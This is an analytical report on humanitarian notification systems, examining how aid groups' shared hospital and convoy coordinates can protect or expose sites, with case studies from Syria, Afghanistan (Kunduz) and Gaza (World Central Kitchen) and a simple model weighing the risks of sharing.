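# When Humanitarian Location Data Becomes Targeting Data

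## How protected locations reach the forces that could strike them

Humanitarian notification means voluntarily telling the parties to an armed conflict where hospitals, shelters, aid warehouses and relief convoys are, so that their forces can spare them. Aid organisations supply the locations, and in most conflicts the United Nations Office for the Coordination of Humanitarian Affairs (OCHA) gathers them and passes them to the armed forces involved. Military planners then have to keep their weapons away from these sites and convoys. Formal notification systems began with the war in Libya in 2011 and have since spread to Syria, Yemen, Gaza, Ukraine and other conflicts.

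Sharing the coordinates of protected places with armed forces has a mixed record, and some forces have struck places whose coordinates they already held. In Syria, some medical organisations stayed out of the system for sharing locations because they worried that recipients would abuse the information, according to Chatham House, a policy institute in London. The same coordinates can be used to avoid a hospital or to strike it, so much depends on who receives them and what they do with them.

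### One clinic's coordinates

The Rakaya Primary Health Care Centre was in a village in opposition-held Idlib, in north-west Syria. An aid organisation working with the UN's population agency gave the centre's coordinates to OCHA, which emailed them to Russia, the Syrian government's ally, in January 2019. On 3 May, an explosion about 15 metres away destroyed the guard room and damaged the entrance, reception and dispensary, and the centre closed. A UN Board of Inquiry later examined the case, and Hamza's *Syria, Deconfliction of Humanitarian Facilities* reproduces extracts from its findings. The coordinates were accurate, and the Board received no evidence of military positions nearby. It thought it highly probable that the Syrian government had carried out the airstrike, but could not reach a conclusive finding.

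The coordinates came from a standard form that aid groups submitted to OCHA. By submitting it, a group vouched that the information was true and correct, and agreed that OCHA could share it with the US-led coalition, Turkey, Russia and the chairs of the diplomatic group on Syria. OCHA forwarded the data unchanged and unchecked. A redesign later in 2019 added a check against a map. Each government had named a contact point to receive the data, but in Rakaya's case OCHA wrote only to the Russian one.

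OCHA set up a notification system for Yemen with the Saudi-led coalition in 2015. Under OCHA's *The Humanitarian Notification System*, an aid group registering a permanent site supplies its GPS coordinates, its name in English and Arabic, its purpose and a contact person. Under OCHA's *No Strike List Guidelines*, the group's security officer and head of mission verify the entry. OCHA's team accepts entries between Sunday and Wednesday and submits them on Thursday morning to the coalition's contact point, the Evacuation and Humanitarian Operations Committee. The committee acknowledges receipt, and OCHA passes the acknowledgement back to the group. On that timetable, a new clinic could wait a week before the coalition had any record of it.

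Convoys involve more paperwork because planners need to know a moving truck's route and timing. The Yemen rules ask for 48 hours' notice, or 24 in an emergency, with a detailed route, a description of any cargo, and photographs of the number plates and of the logo on each vehicle's roof. For ships and aircraft, the aid group also provides a passenger list and scanned passports. Unlike roof markings, passports don't help a pilot recognise a vehicle, so requiring them suggests that the coalition also wanted control over who and what entered Yemen.

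Outsiders can see much less of what happens after a notification reaches the contact point. Chatham House recommends that an armed force set up one central office to receive notifications, collate them and distribute them to the units that plan and conduct operations. Capable militaries will usually compare each entry with their own intelligence. The protected places that survive this process belong on the force's no-strike list, its own list of objects that nobody may attack without special review. OCHA in Yemen also called its index of permanent sites a "No Strike List", which causes confusion. A site in OCHA's index is not on an air force's list unless an officer adds it. The Norwegian Refugee Council (NRC), in *Humanitarian Notification Systems (HNS)*, advises aid workers to drop the phrase because it also encourages the idea that anything missing from the list is a legitimate target.

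In the last step, the locations must get from the planners to the crew that fires. Chatham House cites Israel's 2024 strike on the aid group World Central Kitchen's vehicles in Gaza to show how much depends on this step, since headquarters staff can know about a convoy when the unit watching the road does not.

For Rakaya, the January email proves only that Russia had the clinic's location. OCHA did not send its data to the Syrian government, because it expected Russia to pass them on, and the Board could not establish whether Russia did. If a Syrian aircraft dropped the bomb, its crew may never have had the clinic's position, or may have had it and attacked anyway. The email does not show whether anyone used the Syrian list to pick targets, which is a separate and much-disputed question.

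### Why the view from the air matters

According to Chatham House, formal notification systems tend to appear where the receiving side knows little about the situation on the ground, usually because it is fighting from the air. A pilot who sees only a clinic's roof has less to identify it by than a soldier in the street who can see the queue outside. OCHA has dealt mainly with governments, even in civil wars, on the grounds that only states have conducted significant air operations. For an armed group without aircraft, a red cross or logo painted on the building is more useful than coordinates.

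Cheap drones are weakening that reasoning. *Care in the Crosshairs* (2026), a yearly count by the Safeguarding Health in Conflict Coalition, a network of health and human rights organisations, recorded 410 incidents in 2025 in which drone-delivered explosives affected health care, up from 286 the year before. State forces accounted for about 90 per cent of them. In Sudan, however, the Coalition linked more than three-quarters of the 24 incidents to the Rapid Support Forces, the paramilitary group at war with the army. A notification channel that runs only to governments would not reach the group's drone operators.

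Lists also need updating, which is awkward for a neutral organisation. Suppose an armed group takes over a notified warehouse and fills it with weapons. If the aid group leaves the warehouse on the list, it seems to be shielding a military target. If it removes the warehouse at once, the recipient learns that something there has changed, so the aid group has in effect supplied military intelligence. One workaround that Chatham House describes is to revise the whole list at regular intervals without giving reasons, so that a revealing deletion is hidden among routine ones. NRC adds that aid groups are generally quicker to add sites than to remove them, partly because they fear that removal will make a place more vulnerable.

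### Two acts by two actors

Armed forces have used "deconfliction" since the 1970s to mean keeping allied units in the same area from hitting each other by mistake. Humanitarians borrowed the term, and for years they applied it to the whole process of sharing their locations with armed forces so that those forces would take them into account. Bebbington, Fang-Horvath and colleagues (2022), in *Reviewing Guidance and Perspectives on Humanitarian Notification Systems for Deconfliction*, separate this process into notification, in which an aid organisation tells a party to the conflict where a site or movement is, and deconfliction, in which the military takes that information into account when it plans and carries out operations. In its 2018 field handbook, OCHA told humanitarians to stop using "deconfliction mechanism" as a stand-alone term, since the military does the deconflicting.

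The mechanism's name matters. The UN Board found that some aid groups in Syria had mistaken the mechanism for a replacement of the legal rules on attacks, and it recommended a new name that included "notification". An aid group can submit accurate coordinates, receive an acknowledgement, and still be unable to influence or see what the receiving forces do with that information.

Researchers also know little about what happens to the data after it is sent. Bebbington and colleagues interviewed or convened 29 practitioners and found almost no agreement on what the systems were for, but most participants were humanitarians and few were soldiers. Chatham House similarly complains that the experience of states receiving notifications has had far less attention than that of the organisations sending them. Most of what is publicly known about these systems therefore concerns how the data is sent,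 although fatal failures can just as easily happen afterwards.

### The legal status of a notification

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, protects a clinic because it is a clinic. Attackers may direct force only at fighters and military objectives. They must do everything feasible to verify their targets, and if they doubt whether an ordinarily civilian building is serving a military purpose, they must presume that it is not. These rules apply whether or not anyone has notified the attackers of a site's location. OCHA's procedure for Yemen, *Humanitarian Notification System (HNS)* (2021), states that notification "is not a prerequisite for protection under IHL" and that a missing entry does not change a site's status.

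Belligerents have tried to justify attacks by pointing out that the site was not on a notification list. When the Saudi-led coalition struck a detention facility in Yemen in 2022, its officials defended the attack by saying that no one had notified the coalition of the facility through OCHA or the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). That is not a valid defense under IHL, which required the coalition to find out what the building was even if it was not on the list.

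An aid group that notifies a site does not promise that the site will stay free of military use, and it has no obligation to report fighters nearby. A notified warehouse can become a lawful target if an armed group stores weapons there. An attack on an artillery position can lawfully damage a notified clinic beside it if the attacker has taken the required precautions and the expected civilian harm is not excessive compared with the military gain. A strike on a notified site is therefore not automatically a violation, and investigators have to establish the facts each time, including whether the site was notified. Notification does not change the attacker's duty to check what it is striking, but it makes the check easy and makes it much harder for the attacker to claim afterwards that it did not know what the site was.

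Hospitals have a further protection that is harder to lose. Gillard (2026), in *Addressing the crisis of medical care in armed conflict*, explains that this "specific protection" covers medical facilities that belong to a party to the conflict, or that a party has authorised and keeps under its control. Other clinics still have the general protection of civilian objects. A facility loses specific protection only if someone uses it, outside its humanitarian function, to commit acts harmful to the enemy. Treating wounded fighters does not count. Even then, the attacker must first give a warning, with a reasonable time limit where appropriate, and may act only if the warning goes unheeded. The medical aid organisation Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) says that warring parties often overlook this requirement, which leaves hospitals no chance to answer an allegation or move their patients.

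Gillard objects to the common description of this protection as absolute, because overstating the rule makes every damaged hospital look like proof that the law has collapsed. The conditions for losing protection are still demanding. They apply to one facility at a time and require a warning before an attack. In July 2019, more than two months after the Rakaya strike, Syria's ambassador to the UN wrote that terrorist groups had overrun every health facility in Idlib and that none of the facilities still counted as a civilian object. That blanket statement meets none of the conditions. The Board received nothing to corroborate the claim about Rakaya and found that the centre had been treating patients.

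### Older than the systems

IHL does not mention humanitarian notification systems, as Chatham House and NRC both note, but the idea of telling the enemy where hospitals are is much older than these systems. Article 27 of the 1907 Hague Regulations required attackers in sieges and bombardments to spare hospitals as far as possible, provided they were not being used for military purposes. The besieged had to mark these buildings with visible signs and notify the enemy of the signs beforehand. In June 1915, a British minister recited the article in Parliament to an MP who had asked whether Britain and Germany had any arrangement for protecting particular buildings (Hansard 1915).

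By 1977 notification was no longer a duty. Article 12(3) of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions invites the parties to notify each other of the location of their fixed medical units. Under a firmer earlier draft in United Nations records, the parties "shall, as far as possible, make known to each other" where those units were. Under the final text, a party's failure to notify does not release the other side from its obligation to respect and protect the units, a point the modern systems have had to keep repeating.

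Both articles concern belligerents informing each other, and neither provides for an aid organisation to report on buildings in territory that someone else controls, or for a UN office to relay the information. That arrangement is recent, and its limits come more from practice and negotiation than from any treaty.

### The spread of formal systems

By the early 2000s, aid workers and military liaison officers were already exchanging locations case by case, mostly for convoys. After NATO's 2011 intervention in Libya, these exchanges became a standing procedure, handled through an intermediary. Bebbington and colleagues count at least 13 such systems in 11 conflicts up to 2020. OCHA ran ten and the US Agency for International Development (USAID) ran three.

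| Year | Conflict | Run by |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Libya | OCHA |
| 2013 | Gaza | OCHA |
| 2014 | Iraq | OCHA and USAID |
| 2014 | Syria | OCHA and USAID |
| 2015 | Yemen | OCHA |
| 2017 | Ukraine | OCHA |
| 2017 | South Sudan | OCHA |
| 2017 | Somalia | USAID |
| 2018 | Afghanistan | OCHA |
| 2019 | Nigeria | OCHA |
| 2020 | Mali | OCHA |

The count is a minimum because it excludes informal and direct arrangements. Yemen's notification system began a month after the Saudi-led intervention started. Afghanistan's began more than 16 years after the American intervention started, when aid workers already had many reasons for distrust. The Syrian system was still running in mid-2025, the date of OCHA's *Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), an overview of the sites and movements notified there.

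The lists have also come to cover more kinds of places. In Gaza, OCHA long listed only places that a humanitarian partner runs and is confident nobody uses for anything else. The Syrian list included camps, schools, bakeries, and water and power stations. Yemen's grew to more than 28,000 objects, including cement factories and World Heritage Sites. It also had temporary entries for restaurants and supermarkets that UN staff planned to visit. Chatham House doubts that any armed force can make meaningful use of so many entries in addition to those on its own list, and it attributes the length to incentives on both sides. UN officials do not want to have removed a site that is later bombed, and some militaries cite the length of the list as evidence of how careful they are.

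MSF and the ICRC stay outside the collective systems and notify the parties directly, for reasons of neutrality and independence. MSF negotiates its presence and safety with every party in the area, including armed groups, and sends coordinates as the last step. It will also send the coordinates of a hospital it supports but does not run, if whoever runs the hospital agrees. Some have refused because they feared that notification would make them a target.

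### Attacks on health care

The violence these systems exist to limit has not eased. For the tenth anniversary of the UN Security Council's 2016 resolution on health care in conflict, the heads of the ICRC, the World Health Organization (WHO) and MSF issued a joint call, published by the ICRC as *States should uphold and strengthen the protection of medical care*. They wrote that the situation was worse than when the Council adopted the resolution. WHO has recorded more than 10,400 attacks and about 5,700 deaths in 29 countries and territories since 2018, according to Global Issues' *An attack on healthcare every six hours, and no one held to account* (2026). More than 900 of those attacks and at least 900 of the deaths occurred between January and August 2026. When asked whether anyone had ever been held accountable, the WHO official presenting the figures said that no incident had entered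 "the accountability system".

The Safeguarding Health in Conflict Coalition draws on open sources and partner organisations and reports higher yearly totals. It counted 2,546 incidents in 33 countries in 2025, down from 3,623 in 2024. At least 790 of the 2025 incidents damaged or destroyed a health facility, and 455 health workers were killed that year. The Coalition attributes the fall largely to the ceasefire in Gaza, and cautions that some apparent improvements elsewhere may only mean that clinics had closed or people had stopped reporting.

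Neither total separates notified facilities from the rest, so neither can show whether notification works. The Coalition's figures do allow a rough estimate of how much of the violence notification could affect. Its 410 drone incidents made up 34 per cent of the incidents involving explosive weapons, which implies about 1,200 explosive-weapon incidents, a little under half of the year's total. Much of the remainder is kidnapping, arrest, looting and armed raids. The people who do these things usually know they are in a hospital, so sending its coordinates to an officer would not stop them.

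## Why the same coordinates can protect a hospital or expose it

A hospital's coordinates are dual-use, meaning they can be used to protect the hospital or to harm it. When an aid group sends the coordinates and a bomb later hits the hospital, the staff cannot tell from the damage what went wrong. An officer may have left the email unread or copied the coordinates into a list of targets, or an outsider may have obtained them. These failures have different remedies, so they need separate definitions.

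### Ignored, misused and leaked

A recipient has *ignored* a notification if the data reached it but did not change what its forces did. This covers a careless force whose liaison office never passes the list to the planners, and a ruthless one whose planners read the list and attack as they would have anyway. To show that a notification was ignored, an investigator needs proof of receipt and evidence that the same attack would have happened without the data. Good evidence would be a target file drawn up before the notification arrived, or a finding that the force hit notified hospitals about as often as similar hospitals nearby that had never sent in their coordinates.

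A recipient has *misused* the data if it used them for any purpose other than sparing the site, even if nobody was hurt. Practitioners told Bebbington and colleagues that aid groups in Yemen could often pass military checkpoints only with paperwork proving they had given notice of the trip, which turned a voluntary notice into a permit. Using the data to pick the site as a target is the gravest form of misuse and much harder to prove, because the investigator has to show that the data changed the attacker's choice, which a target file citing the UN's list would prove.

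Errors in the data can also help show whether an attacker used it. If a form places a hospital several hundred metres from its true position and a bomb lands on the listed position, the attacker was almost certainly working from the form. If the bomb lands on the real hospital, the attacker found the building some other way. *The UN Failed to Save Hospitals in Syria*, Asharq Al-Awsat's republished version of a New York Times investigation, describes a case of the second kind. The coordinates submitted for a hospital bombed in May 2019 pointed to an unrelated structure about 765 metres to the north. They cannot have guided that bomb, although someone could still have learned from the entry that there was a hospital in the area to look for.

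Data has *leaked* if it reached someone the provider had not agreed should have it, even if nobody acts on it. The evidence is a copy in that person's hands, and it is stronger if the copy repeats a misspelling or wrong digit found only in the aid group's form. It is often hard to establish what the provider agreed to. The Syrian form named Russia and not the Syrian government, yet relief workers told the Times that they took part knowing Russia would almost certainly pass the data to its ally. It is arguable whether knowing this amounted to agreeing to it. In *The United Nations Should Reveal the Medical Facilities That Have Been Targeted* (2019), the monitoring group Syrian Network for Human Rights also feared a leak through the UN itself, because OCHA's office in Turkey shared the data with its office in Damascus, where the government could pressure staff.

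A strike on a notified hospital may involve none of these failures. A bomb aimed at a military target can miss and hit a hospital, even if the crew had the hospital marked on its map.

### Struck after notification, or because of it

On 12 March 2018, the UN received the details of a hospital in Arbin, in the besieged Eastern Ghouta district near Damascus. On 20 March a direct strike hit it, The Telegraph reported. It was one of four facilities that, according to *UN investigating attacks on Syrian hospitals after locations shared with Russia*, were attacked that year after Russia and the United States had received their coordinates. The eight-day gap is suspicious, but it does not show that sharing the coordinates led to the strike. In February alone, 26 medical facilities were targeted in Eastern Ghouta, according to a statement on ReliefWeb, OCHA's document service. At nearly one a day,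 some hospitals there were likely to be attacked in any eight-day period, whether or not anyone had shared their coordinates.

Whether sharing a hospital's coordinates protected or exposed it depends on what would have happened if its staff had told no one, and nobody can observe that. The nearest substitute is to compare how often notified hospitals and hospitals that stayed off the list were hit, which requires the number hit and the number not hit in each group. News reports mostly supply only the number of notified hospitals that were hit. Think Global Health, in an interview with a health expert, reported that Syrian facilities were more likely to be targeted after the UN shared their locations. Supporting that claim requires all four counts, because it is about rates.

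Even a full comparison of listed and unlisted hospitals can mislead, because hospitals did not join the list at random. According to the Syrian Network for Human Rights, organisations shared the coordinates of between 20 and 50 per cent of medical facilities, and only those that Syrian and Russian forces could easily have found anyway. The listed hospitals were therefore more exposed to begin with, and would probably have suffered more strikes even if the UN had never shared the list. Listed hospitals could also suffer more strikes if aid groups register them when they expect an offensive.

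Individual cases point both ways. Dr Hamza al-Khatib, who ran the last hospital in besieged Aleppo, refused to share its location and credits this for its survival, according to Syria Justice and Accountability Centre's *UN Fails to Acknowledge Own Failures in Hospital Attacks Inquiry* (2020). But in February 2020, air strikes put two hospitals in the town of Daret Izza out of service, and *To share or not to share?* (Abyad, 2020) reports that both had also declined to share their coordinates. Nineteen days earlier, an attack had killed 12 people at Al-Shami hospital in Ariha, which had shared its coordinates.

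The best evidence of how coordinates were used is in the recipient's files. According to RFE/RL, the UN's humanitarian chief said in June 2019 he had asked Russia how it was using them. Radio recordings are less conclusive. Deccan Herald reported that a Russian controller gave a pilot a hospital's exact coordinates, which points to a deliberate strike but does not show where the controller got them.

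### True information that can do harm

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Several of the types he describes apply to a list of hospitals. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An enemy hazard arises when information makes an enemy stronger. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to something, even if it is already public, because an adversary with countless options has to search for the useful ones.

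Bostrom also describes an information infrastructure misuse hazard, in which a system works as specified but serves a harmful purpose. Examples include a notification system that promptly delivers accurate coordinates to an air force that wants to bomb hospitals, and software that predicts where civilians are sheltering, if someone who wants to harm them gets it.

Bostrom thought that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to carry on as though it did not exist, because the benefits of information can far outweigh its harms and ignorance has dangers of its own. For a hospital, the danger of ignorance is that a crew could mistake the building for a barracks. Bostrom's paper catalogues the hazards but does not try to weigh them against the benefits.

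In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Peter Swire (2004) proposed judging disclosure in computer security by how much it helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. If it mainly helps defenders, openness is better, as advocates of open-source software argue. If it mainly helps attackers, secrecy is better, as with troop movements. Disclosing information that is already public changes little. Hospital coordinates are a harder case because they can help both sides a great deal.

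Security researchers can reduce the harm from a software flaw by limiting who hears about it. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared flaws disclosed in full with flaws disclosed through limited channels, and found that full disclosure speeds up attacks. An aid group can also limit who gets a hospital's coordinates, but it cannot share them only with defenders, because the air force it is asking to spare the hospital could also bomb it. The coordinates also stay useful to an attacker until the hospital moves, whereas a software flaw stops mattering once everyone has patched it.

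### Weighing the two risks

The decision therefore depends on what the recipient wants. Let p be the chance that it wants to spare the site. A recipient that wants to spare a hospital can still hit it by accident, and sharing lowers that risk. A hostile recipient can attack it on purpose, and sharing may raise that risk. Sharing makes the hospital safer overall when

p × (fall in accidental-strike risk) > (1 − p) × (rise in deliberate-strike risk).

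The numbers in this example are invented. Over a year, a well-meaning recipient has a 4 per cent chance of hitting the hospital by accident without the coordinates and a 1 per cent chance with them. A hostile recipient has a 20 per cent chance of attacking it without the coordinates and a 26 per cent chance with them. Sharing therefore lowers the risk by 3 percentage points if the recipient is well-meaning and raises it by 6 if the recipient is hostile. If p is the probability that the recipient is well-meaning, sharing helps only when 3p is greater than 6(1 − p), so p must be above two thirds.

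| Chance that the recipient wants to spare the site | Risk if the hospital keeps quiet | Risk if it shares | Effect of sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 7.2% | 6.0% | 1.2 points safer |
| 0.5 | 12.0% | 13.5% | 1.5 points more dangerous |

The 7.2 per cent, for instance, is 0.8 × 4 plus 0.2 × 20. With these numbers, an aid group that thinks good faith is more likely than not (p = 0.6) should still withhold the coordinates.

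Chatham House considers the parties' good faith a precondition for a notification system. It reports that humanitarians chose not to set one up with the Houthis in Yemen, partly because they feared the group would abuse notifications of movements. In the model, the good faith required depends on how much sharing changes the risks of accidental and deliberate strikes. If a careful air force were bombing a crowded city and notification cut the accident risk from 12 per cent to 1, sharing would help at any p above about 35 per cent. But the formula counts every strike equally. If a deliberate strike did twice the harm of an accidental one, the original threshold would rise from 67 to 80 per cent.

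The example also shows how misleading a list of bombed hospitals can be. If 1,000 hospitals at p = 0.8 each share their coordinates with a different recipient, about 60 of them are hit. The notification causes only 12 of those strikes, and the other 48 would have happened anyway. Sharing also prevents 24 accidental strikes, but nobody can tell which hospitals escaped. The public record would show 60 hospitals bombed by forces that had their coordinates, and the policy would look disastrous even though it had spared 12 hospitals on balance. If all 1,000 hospitals faced a single air force instead, about 10 would be hit if it meant well and about 260 if it did not.

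### Changing the assumptions

The most doubtful number in the example is the 6-point rise in deliberate attacks. For many hospitals, the marginal information in a notification, meaning what the recipient did not already know, may be close to nothing. Dr Hassan Rabea, who managed one of the largest hospitals in Idlib city, told Abyad that hospitals are large public buildings whose location is no secret. Other hospitals had pointed out that Russia had satellite images and surveillance aircraft overhead. Rabea's hospital shared its coordinates, since "it makes very little difference". Obaida Dandoush, who worked for an aid group supporting the Daret Izza hospitals, also thought the attacks would happen either way, and said they had declined to share coordinates because sharing had produced no results.

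If a hostile recipient already knows everything in the notification, sharing adds no risk and helps at any p above zero. But a well-meaning recipient with the same satellites and aircraft does not need the list either, so the 3-point gain may vanish. Rabea and Dandoush largely agreed about the facts and made opposite choices, which is not surprising if sharing did little to help or harm.

Even when a recipient could have found the buildings itself, a list confirms which ones are hospitals and saves the work of searching, which is Bostrom's attention hazard. Some hospitals were hard to find. By 2018 many in opposition areas of Syria had moved into reinforced basements or caves and stopped displaying the protective emblem, according to The Century Foundation, an American think tank. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that hiding cuts the risk of a deliberate attack to 5 per cent but doubles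 the risk of an accidental one to 8 per cent, because nobody can recognise the place. If sharing the location changes those risks to 26 and 1 per cent, it lowers the risk by 7 points in the good case and raises it by 21 in the bad one. Sharing then reduces the overall risk only if p, the probability of the good case, is above 75 per cent.

Notification might instead deter a hostile recipient, because an air force that holds the coordinates cannot easily claim it hit a hospital by mistake. In April 2018, twelve organisations running 60 clinics in north-west Syria joined the UN system in the hope of deterring attacks, though they said openly that they did not trust Russia or the Syrian government to respect the law. If fear of prosecution cut the risk of deliberate attack from 20 per cent to 15, sharing would help at every value of p. If it only limited the rise, to 24 per cent instead of 26,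 the threshold would fall from 67 to 57 per cent.

The model gives a rough measure of how much harder it becomes to plead a mistake once a hospital has shared its coordinates. For an observer who starts at p = 0.8, a strike on a hospital that never shared its coordinates should lower p to about 0.44, since an accident is still quite plausible. A strike on a notified hospital should lower it to about 0.13. But observers' beliefs won't deter an attacker unless there are consequences. Jan Egeland, a former UN adviser on Syria, told the Times that notification systems can work if loud and reliable investigations back them up. By then, Russia had cast 14 Security Council vetoes on Syria. A UN representative who asked al-Khatib for his Aleppo hospital's coordinates would not promise that the UN would blame Russia if the hospital was then bombed.

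Recipients can also have different intentions. In Afghanistan and Yemen, where only one coalition was flying, MSF regularly shared the coordinates of all its hospitals with all the militaries. It found the situation far more muddled in Syria, where two rival coalitions were flying. As long as the risks are small, the gains and losses from each recipient can be added up. Suppose one air force has p = 0.95 and another has p = 0.4, with the original risks for both. Telling the first lowers the hospital's risk by about 2.6 points and telling the second raises it by 2.4, so telling both lowers it by only about 0.2 points. Telling only the trustworthy one is much better, provided it does not pass the data on.

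Sharing a hospital's coordinates with a trustworthy government helps only if that government has aircraft nearby. During the 2019 offensive in Idlib, Britain's UN ambassador said that only Russia and Syria were flying in the area. If so, the United States and Turkey could do little to protect a clinic there, however carefully they handled its coordinates.

### Errors, time and consent

All of this assumes that the coordinates are right. After questions from the Times, one relief group in Syria discovered that it had sent the UN wrong locations for 14 of its 19 sites. A pharmacist had logged them, and in eight months nobody at the UN had asked for a correction. Wrong coordinates don't help a careful pilot avoid a hospital, so if only five in 19 are right, the average fall in accident risk shrinks from 3 points to 0.8. A hostile force with surveillance aircraft might still find the hospitals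 from their names and rough positions. If the increase in the risk of deliberate attack stayed at 6 points, the threshold would rise from 67 to 88 per cent.

Errors also give recipients a reason to dismiss the whole list. Russia's UN ambassador claimed to have found 12 false coordinates in July 2019 alone. Some of his claims were untrue, but the Times found that at least three relief groups had submitted wrong locations. According to Bebbington and colleagues, some aid groups in Syria deliberately sent false coordinates after attacks on notified sites. That may have kept their real locations from being misused, but it made the list less useful to any recipient acting in good faith.

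The model also treats p as fixed, although intentions change. Bostrom raises a similar worry about government databases, which a trustworthy government may build and an untrustworthy one may later inherit. Russia withdrew from the Syrian notification arrangements in 2020, according to Chatham House, but it still has the coordinates it received. Aid groups cannot take back data they have sent. For a fixed hospital, then, p has to be the chance that everyone who may hold the data will mean well for as long as the hospital stays where it is, which is lower than the chance that today's recipient means well now. This is less of a problem for convoys, because their routes are usually out of date within a day or so.

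The overall risk also does not show whether the people inside the hospital accepted it. Dr Munzer al-Khalil, head of the Idlib Health Directorate, told the Times that many donors would not support medical facilities outside the UN system, which left them with little choice. The Syrian American Medical Society, one of the twelve organisations that joined in 2018, said it had consulted its teams at length and had the full endorsement of the doctors in the hospitals. Patients are mostly absent from these accounts. The practitioners in Bebbington and colleagues' study disagreed about whether to tell patients that a site had been notified, because some feared they would stay away. People interviewed for *The cascading impacts of attacks on health in Syria* said the threat of violence alone kept some sick people from seeking care. If an aid group says nothing, patients may keep coming without being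 asked whether they accept the risk.

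## Locations that were shared and not acted on

A recipient that wants to spare a hospital must still get its coordinates to whoever is about to fire. Investigators have traced in detail how this failed in two strikes, on an MSF hospital in Afghanistan in 2015 and on an aid convoy in Gaza in 2024. In both, the information reached a headquarters but not the people firing, who misidentified what they saw. In other cases, commanders seem to have decided to strike a notified site anyway, or not to have cared enough to check. Better data transmission would prevent only some of these strikes.

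### The hospital in Kunduz

MSF had run a trauma centre in Kunduz, in northern Afghanistan, since 2011, under agreements with the government and the Taliban. On 28 September 2015 fighting broke out in the city, and by evening the Taliban controlled the area around the hospital. The next day MSF emailed the hospital's coordinates again to the US Department of Defense, the US Army in Kabul and two Afghan ministries, according to the internal review it published a month after the strike on the hospital (MSF, 2015). Both American recipients confirmed receipt and said they had passed the coordinates to the appropriate people. A UN intermediary also sent them to Resolute Support, the NATO-led mission.

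Shortly after 2 a.m. on 3 October, an American AC-130 gunship opened fire on the main hospital building. The attack killed 42 people, 14 of them MSF staff, according to MSF (2016).

CENTCOM (2016), the US military command responsible for the region, released the American investigation the following April. The investigators, led by three generals from outside Afghanistan, interviewed more than 65 witnesses and concluded that nobody in the aircraft or the special forces unit it was supporting knew the target was a medical facility. The crew was looking for a Taliban-held building about 400 metres away. CENTCOM's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* adds that the hospital roughly matched the description the crew had received. It also confirms that MSF had supplied the correct coordinates and that the military had entered them properly in its no-strike database,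 which the crew could not readily access during the strike.

The Washington Times (2016) reported that the planners of the operation to retake Kunduz had a no-strike list that included the hospital, but nobody added it to the plan, and the version of the plan on the aircraft's computers lacked it. The crew then took off 69 minutes early, without time to load more data. An officer in the operations centre remembered seeing a sheet of paper showing the hospital's position at least two days before the strike.

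Loading the list would not have been enough on its own. The building the crew meant to attack really was a Taliban position, so checking it against the list would have found no match. Someone would also have had to check the building the crew was actually aiming at.

MSF's review describes a precise attack that could have been either deliberate or mistaken. The gunship hit the main building repeatedly, left the rest of the compound comparatively untouched, and the building matched the coordinates MSF had sent. A crew that had mistaken the hospital for the Taliban building would also have hit it precisely, and any accurate attack on the main building would match the coordinates because MSF took its reading directly in front of it. The events of the preceding days are harder to dismiss as evidence against an accident. On 1 October a US official in Washington had asked MSF whether large numbers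 of Taliban were "holed up" in the hospital, and MSF had replied that wounded Taliban fighters were among its patients. Staff had put two MSF flags on the roof, and the hospital was one of the few buildings in the city with full electric light. CENTCOM says the crew could not readily see any red cross or red crescent at night. The official's question doesn't show what the gunship crew believed, but it helps explain why MSF still had many questions when the investigation came out.

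MSF also tried to stop the attack while it was going on. It first called Resolute Support to report the bombing at 2.19 a.m., 11 minutes after the shooting started on CENTCOM's timing, and then contacted the ICRC, OCHA and the Pentagon. At 2.52 an officer at Resolute Support replied, "I'm sorry to hear that, I still do not know what happened". CENTCOM says that relayed messages eventually reached the special forces commander on the ground, who halted the strike at about 2.38. MSF says it lasted until between 3 and 3.15, and its log records staff still pleading for an end to the strikes at 2.56. The hospital was on fire by 3.04, which may have made it hard to tell when the shooting ended, but the two accounts still conflict. Even on CENTCOM's timing, the strike continued for 19 minutes after MSF's first call, although the force had the hospital's coordinates on file.

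CENTCOM's remedies mostly addressed how location data reached its forces. Crews now fly with the no-strike database already loaded, staff verified the coordinates of MSF and similar facilities, and MSF received direct contact details for the American command centre. More than 9,000 personnel received extra training. Sixteen service members faced possible discipline, and none faced criminal charges.

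### The World Central Kitchen convoy

The aid group World Central Kitchen (WCK) had unusually good relations with the Israeli military. The office that handled its notifications, the Coordination and Liaison Administration, considered it a model for other organisations. WCK submitted the vehicles, the planned route and photographs of the staff for each movement. An Israeli drone nevertheless fired on its three vehicles, one after another, in central Gaza on the night of 1 April 2024, killing seven people.

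The Israeli military investigated within 72 hours. Because one of the dead, Zomi Frankcom, was Australian, Australia sent its own adviser, Mark Binskin, a former head of its armed forces. His findings are in the Australian Government's *Special Adviser Public Report on the Government of Israel's Response* (2024). Binskin had no investigative powers, but he interviewed senior officers and watched 90 minutes of unedited drone video. The video had no sound, so he could not hear the operators talking to each other.

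The CLA translated WCK's plan and sent it to Israel's Southern Command, whose order for the night dealt mainly with the jetty where the food was landing. The convoy's movements were in an annex that Southern Command distributed separately some hours later. The details never reached the drone operators or the brigade controlling the strike. The vehicles had WCK's logo on their roofs, but the operators could not see it in the dark.

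The operators did see a gunman, a local guard who fired into the air from the top of one of eight aid trucks driving towards WCK's warehouse. Brigade staff concluded that Hamas was hijacking the convoy and asked the CLA. The CLA had no direct line to the convoy and ended up messaging WCK's headquarters in the United States, which eventually reached a colleague in Gaza by WhatsApp. The reply was that the guards had "fake guns". These exchanges seem to have continued after the missiles hit.

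Outside the warehouse, brigade staff asked for permission to attack the escort vehicles. Their superiors refused because the vehicles were too close to the aid convoy, and the division's commander ordered no more strikes around humanitarian convoys that night. The vehicle carrying the gunmen then drove north, and a drone followed it for about three minutes until the men went into another warehouse. The three WCK vehicles drove west. A drone operator had mistakenly reported that a WCK driver was putting a gun into one of them. The brigade's staff decided that the situation had changed because the vehicles had left the trucks, and opened fire. After the first missile, survivors moved to the second vehicle, and after the second missile to the third. The Israeli inquiry found that the crew should have identified each vehicle again before the next strike, and that the later strikes broke the military's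 rules of engagement.

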